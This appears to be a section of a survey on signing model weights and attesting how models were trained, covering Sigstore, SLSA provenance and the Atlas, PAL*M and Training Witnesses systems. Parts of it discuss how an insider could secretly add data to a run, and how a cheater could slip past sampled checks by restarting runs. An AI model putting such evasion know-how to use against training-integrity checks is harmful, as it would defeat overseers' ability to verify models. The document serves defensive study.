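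Short lifetimes also remove most of the need for revocation, which means declaring a certificate invalid before it expires. A thief who copies a one-hour certificate can use it for an hour at most. But if the thief's program stays on the machine, it can keep collecting new certificates until day 60. An administrator can stop this by deleting the registration entry. With default settings, the change should reach the agents within seconds, although the last certificate issued will work until it expires.

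Signatures are harder to withdraw. If the company discovers on day 45 that somebody took over the control plane on day 30, the standard check will still accept the false statements signed in those 15 days, because each certificate was valid when the intruder used it. The company has to publish a list of statements to reject, and verifiers have to consult it.

Timestamps make that list much shorter. If the control plane signed after every segment, statements from before day 30 are still good evidence. If it was set to sign only once, at the end, the intruder could have rewritten the whole record back to day 1.

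### Checking the signatures years later

A regulator might want to check the weights in 2031, long after the run's certificates have expired. The company should store each signature with its certificate, timestamp and proof of inclusion in the log. The regulator would also need the public keys that Fulcio, Rekor and the timestamp authority used in 2026.

Sigstore distributes its keys through The Update Framework, a system for delivering files securely. Five keyholders from different companies and universities control the root keys. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* describes delivering a new log's key through this system so that users don't have to install it by hand. Rekor now starts a new log every year and archives the old ones. Version 2 also dropped the search index, according to NVIDIA, so a company that kept only the weights might have trouble finding the log entry for them.

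The repository name in a certificate may belong to somebody else by 2031, so the provenance should include the repository's permanent ID number.

Future quantum computers may also be powerful enough to break today's signature methods, which would let someone forge a certificate and a timestamp that both appeared to date from 2026. Sigstore wants people to be able to sign with quantum-resistant keys as soon as possible (*Cosign v3 is now available*). To protect existing signatures, the company could get a new timestamp on the whole stored record from a timestamp authority with a quantum-resistant key, but it would have to do so before the old methods failed.

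## What has been signed and attested for machine-learning models so far

Someone who downloads a model may want to know who signed the weights, whether they have changed since, and what process produced them. Suppose the company behind the invented 60-day run signs and publishes its final weights. If a thief alters the file, its digest no longer matches the signature. If the thief then signs the altered file, the new signature carries the wrong identity. But if an employee secretly added data to the run before the company signed, both the digest and the identity are correct, and only a reliable record of the training could reveal the extra data.

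CoSAI's paper on signing groups the first two claims as "integrity claims" and calls the third a "provenance claim". It also allows claims about a model's properties, such as its score on a benchmark. Each claim comes with the identity of whoever makes it, but a signature doesn't make the claim true. If a claim is false, CoSAI's remedy is for consumers to place less trust in whoever made it.

### Signing finished weights

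According to Chaudhuri and colleagues, Hugging Face lets developers sign models with long-lived GPG keys, but few did in 2024, probably because managing the keys was too much work. OpenSSF also noted that model hubs did not show whether an uploaded model matched what its makers had intended during training.

OpenSSF's model-signing software, which reached version 1.0 in April 2025, lets a developer sign a model's folder with one command and a user verify it with another. The user must specify the expected signer's identity in the verification command. The software also accepts self-signed certificates, but these support only the first claim, because anyone can create one in any name.

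With Sigstore, a developer or a training job can sign a model. A signature from the job is not provenance, because it shows only that a program with the job's identity signed the weights, not that it trained them. Sigstore's announcement of version 1.0 describes trusted provenance for machine-learning workflows as "a future step", and CoSAI still listed it among the software's planned features that September.

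When the developer signs also matters. Red Hat says a valid signature confirms that a model is exactly what its creators intended, which is true only if nobody tampered with the weights before signing. CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible, and again at publication, because an insider could alter the model in between.

Signing is fast enough for large checkpoints. In Sigstore's tests, signing a 14-gigabyte model took 2.1 seconds. At that rate, one machine would sign a five-terabyte checkpoint in about 12 minutes, and the hypothetical run's 128 machines could split the work and finish in about six seconds. Chaudhuri and colleagues preferred to sign every checkpoint when a long job runs on shared machines, so that an attacker couldn't make the job resume from a corrupted one. But in 2024 their software left this off by default because of the possible delay.

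The best evidence of adoption comes from NVIDIA's NGC catalog. CoSAI reports that every model NVIDIA has published there since March 2025 has carried an OpenSSF signature, and calls NGC the first major model hub to do this. OpenSSF also describes an experiment with Kaggle, another model hub, that tied signed models to their authors' identities. The signing software, *model-signing*, has since reached version 1.1.1.

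CoSAI describes three stages of maturity:

1. **Basic artifact integrity.** The developer treats the model as an opaque file and signs it.
2. **Signature chaining and lineage.** Signatures also link the model to what it depends on, such as the model it started from.
3. **Structured attestations.** Signed records describe how the developer made the model, and software checks them against an organization's policies.

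NVIDIA's signatures belong to CoSAI's first stage. The stages don't correspond to SLSA levels, because they depend on what a developer records, while SLSA levels also depend on who controls the record. Even the third stage, as CoSAI describes it, would allow a training job to write its own provenance, which would reach only Build L1.

### Provenance from ordinary build tools

Google (2023) argued that a training process "can be thought of as a 'build'". A prototype called *SLSA for Models* applies this idea by generating SLSA provenance for models trained on GitHub Actions or Google Cloud. Its example trains a model on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of 60,000 small images, and can save the result in any of six TensorFlow or PyTorch formats.

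*SLSA for Models on Google Cloud Platform* gives the steps for the second version. A Tekton pipeline fetches the code, trains the model and uploads it. Tekton Chains, which runs outside the job, then signs the provenance. The machines have four virtual processors each and no GPUs.

The project's documentation leaves GPUs and training that takes several hours for future work, so the example jobs, whose run times it doesn't give, were presumably shorter. It doesn't claim a SLSA level. The Google Cloud guide installs Chains on the same cluster that trains the model, so the training job may share a machine with the signing program, separated only by containers, which would fit L2 better than L3.

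The prototype also had trouble with TensorFlow models saved as folders. It could generate provenance for every file in the folder, but the digests differed from the one the signing software computed. Users couldn't match the provenance to the signature just by comparing digests, so the project postponed full support until SLSA had a standard method.

Google was also adopting SLSA's format for its own models in 2024, according to Chaudhuri and colleagues. Signed provenance would tie each model to the service account that trained it, so an insider couldn't replace the weights unnoticed. They didn't claim a build level, and called the higher levels "particularly challenging" because training is long, expensive and hard to isolate. They added that training is usually not fully scripted, and that many training libraries let engineers "sideload" new data or code into a running job.

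They considered three ways to record what a job used:

- The libraries that load data and save checkpoints can keep a log, but it misses any program that reads files another way.
- The storage system's own logs cover every file access, but it is hard to work out which dataset or model each access belongs to.
- A sandbox can block everything outside a declared list of inputs and outputs. This gives the most complete record, but the organization has to make every team use it.

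Google was exploring the second approach, which is the easiest to add to existing training jobs and keeps the record out of the job's control. The sandbox is close to SLSA's former requirement for hermetic builds.

Neither Google's paper nor CoSAI's account of NVIDIA claims that a training pipeline meets a particular SLSA level. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 report by Anthropic and Pattern Labs as an example of AI companies exploring confidential VMs, but that report is about running finished models rather than training them.

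### Attesting the training itself

Several research systems try to produce evidence about the training process that doesn't depend on trusting whoever runs it.

**Atlas** is a prototype from Intel that runs the training code inside a trusted execution environment. A program running alongside the training job computes digests of its inputs and outputs, then signs a record with a key generated inside that environment. Each record includes the digests of earlier records about its inputs, so the records form a chain. They use a format from C2PA, a standard first used to show where photographs and videos came from. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* extends the standard to models, their training data and the training environment.

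Spoczynski and colleagues used Atlas to fine-tune BERT, an early language model, and text-ranking models built on models with about 2 billion parameters. Atlas added less than 8% to training time in preliminary tests. It lacks attestation for GPUs, a serious gap because GPUs do nearly all the computation in training a large model.

**PAL\*M** adds GPU attestation. It runs training in an Intel TDX confidential VM with one Nvidia H100. Chantasantitam and colleagues also wanted to close a gap they found in Atlas, which hashes whole dataset files that somebody could change before the job reads them. PAL\*M instead hashes each record at the moment the job reads it and multiplies the results:

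D = h(d₁‖1) × h(d₂‖2) × … × h(dₙ‖n), modulo a 2,048-bit prime

Here dᵢ is a record and i is its position in the dataset. Like Gan and Ghodsi's lattice hash, D is the same whatever order the job reads the records in, so it doesn't show the training order. Including i means that swapping two records on the disk changes D.

Training GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, took about 401 minutes without these measurements and 425 with them, an increase of 5.9%. (Chantasantitam and colleagues give 5.6% because they divide by the longer time.) When the whole dataset fitted in protected memory, one hash was enough and the overhead was about 0.01%. Fine-tuning models of up to 8 billion parameters took at most about 2% longer.

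These percentages exclude the overhead of the confidential VM itself. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, warns that such protection can add substantial overhead to training, and Asad and Grunseid measured 11–24% on eight GPUs. Their slowdown came from encrypted traffic between GPUs, which PAL\*M avoids because it uses only one.

**Training Witnesses** doesn't need special hardware. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, check a small random sample of training steps while the run is in progress:

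1. Before and after each step, the system computes a short fingerprint of the weights and another of the optimizer's state. It also records a digest of the batch of data.
2. Once it has fixed these values, it uses them to generate a random number that decides whether to check the step. In the main tests, it checked 1% of steps.
3. If it checks the step, it repeats the calculation with the declared training code and compares the results.
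4. It signs the record, links it to the previous one and discards the signing key.

The system computes the weight fingerprint at every step, so the fingerprint has to be quick to compute. It multiplies each matrix of weights by a fixed, much narrower matrix and hashes the product. A change to a few weights will almost certainly alter the product. An attacker could look for a change spread over many weights that leaves the product the same, but in Liu and Sharma's tests, even attacks designed this way couldn't change the model's behavior much without being detected.

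If somebody uses undeclared data in k steps, the chance that at least one of those steps is checked is 1 − 0.99ᵏ. That is 63% for 100 steps and more than 99% for 500, but only 1% for a single step. Liu and Sharma argue that a cheater would need about 100 full training runs, on average, to get past the checks. By this formula, that holds only for a cheater who alters about 458 steps, while someone who alters one step will usually succeed on the first run.

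Trusting the system's results also requires trusting its checking program, which runs on the trainer's machines. Liu and Sharma obfuscate the program's code and assume that the trainer can't extract its secrets or change how it works. That assumption may be good enough for a research leaderboard, the use they propose, but it gives weak assurance to a regulator who suspects a well-funded company. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) instead puts the checker in a protected part of the processor, where it recomputes a sample of the work done by an ordinary GPU.

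Zero-knowledge proofs would require less trust. They let one party prove it did a calculation correctly without revealing the data, but they are still very slow. One system that Liu and Sharma cite takes just under a second to prove one update of a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to model size, one update of a 405-billion-parameter model could take 11 hours.

| System | Largest model trained | Hardware | Added training time | Main thing a verifier has to trust |
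|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas | Fine-tuning of models with about 2 billion parameters | Intel processors with TDX | Under 8% | Intel's hardware, and any GPU the job uses |
| PAL\*M | 124 million parameters from scratch; fine-tuning of 8 billion | TDX and one H100 | Up to 5.9% from scratch, on top of the confidential VM | Intel's and Nvidia's hardware |
| Training Witnesses | 2.02 billion parameters from scratch | Two H100s | Up to 19% | A disguised program on the trainer's machines |

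### How far these tests are from a real training run

Of these systems, Training Witnesses attested the largest model trained from scratch, but Liu and Sharma measured its speed over only 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text a language model reads. A common rule of thumb is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, or 40 billion for a model of this size, so the test covered about 0.25% of a normal run. PAL\*M's GPT-2 run took about seven hours on one GPU, and the invented run uses roughly 200,000 times as much GPU time.

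None of these systems' main experiments includes a run that failed and resumed, or one that somebody changed partway through, and such runs may be harder to attest than large ones. Atlas and PAL\*M also leave training across several machines for future work.

PAL\*M produces its signed evidence only after an operation finishes, so a machine failure on day 3 would leave the first three days without any. PAL\*M's design would allow the company to treat each segment as a separate operation and link the results.

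Interruptions are a bigger problem for Training Witnesses, because its security proof assumes that the verifier rejects any run that stops early. Without that rule, a cheater could keep restarting until the random checks missed the altered steps. But the rule would also make the invented run fail at its first broken GPU. The verifier could instead accept each segment separately and investigate every restart, but hardware fails so often in large runs that a cheater could easily blame it for a deliberate restart.

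The engineer's change on day 20 would probably fail too. Liu and Sharma count the learning-rate schedule as part of the training state, and the state at the end of one step has to match the state at the start of the next. If an engineer lowers the rate by hand between two steps, the states differ, as they would if somebody had tampered with the run. The team would have to declare a new run with the new rate, starting from the old checkpoint.

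### Do existing software tools carry over?

Chaudhuri and colleagues write that there is "no need to reinvent the wheel" and propose treating models much like ordinary software. The work on signing supports this view. The OpenSSF signing format reuses in-toto statements, the DSSE envelope and Sigstore's signature bundles, and CoSAI reports that NVIDIA added the format to its publishing process without difficulty. The SLSA prototype also used Tekton Chains much as an ordinary software project would.

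The opposing view is that these tools protect only the package that comes out of training. Spoczynski and colleagues call model signing a "crucial building block" that needs other tools to trace a model's full history. Chaudhuri and colleagues' own paper partly supports this view. They conclude that high SLSA levels would need custom training services that support GPUs and similar chips and that whoever starts the job can't control.

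Both views fit the evidence, because they concern different claims. Existing tools can show that weights are unchanged and who signed them, even for very large models, and the remaining work is mostly to get developers and users to adopt them. For claims about the training process, the tools provide a format and a way to sign it, but somebody still has to build a training platform that can observe a long, interrupted run and record it reliably. The SLSA prototype doesn't show that this is possible, because it ran a short job on ordinary processors, which lacks the features that make training different from a software build.
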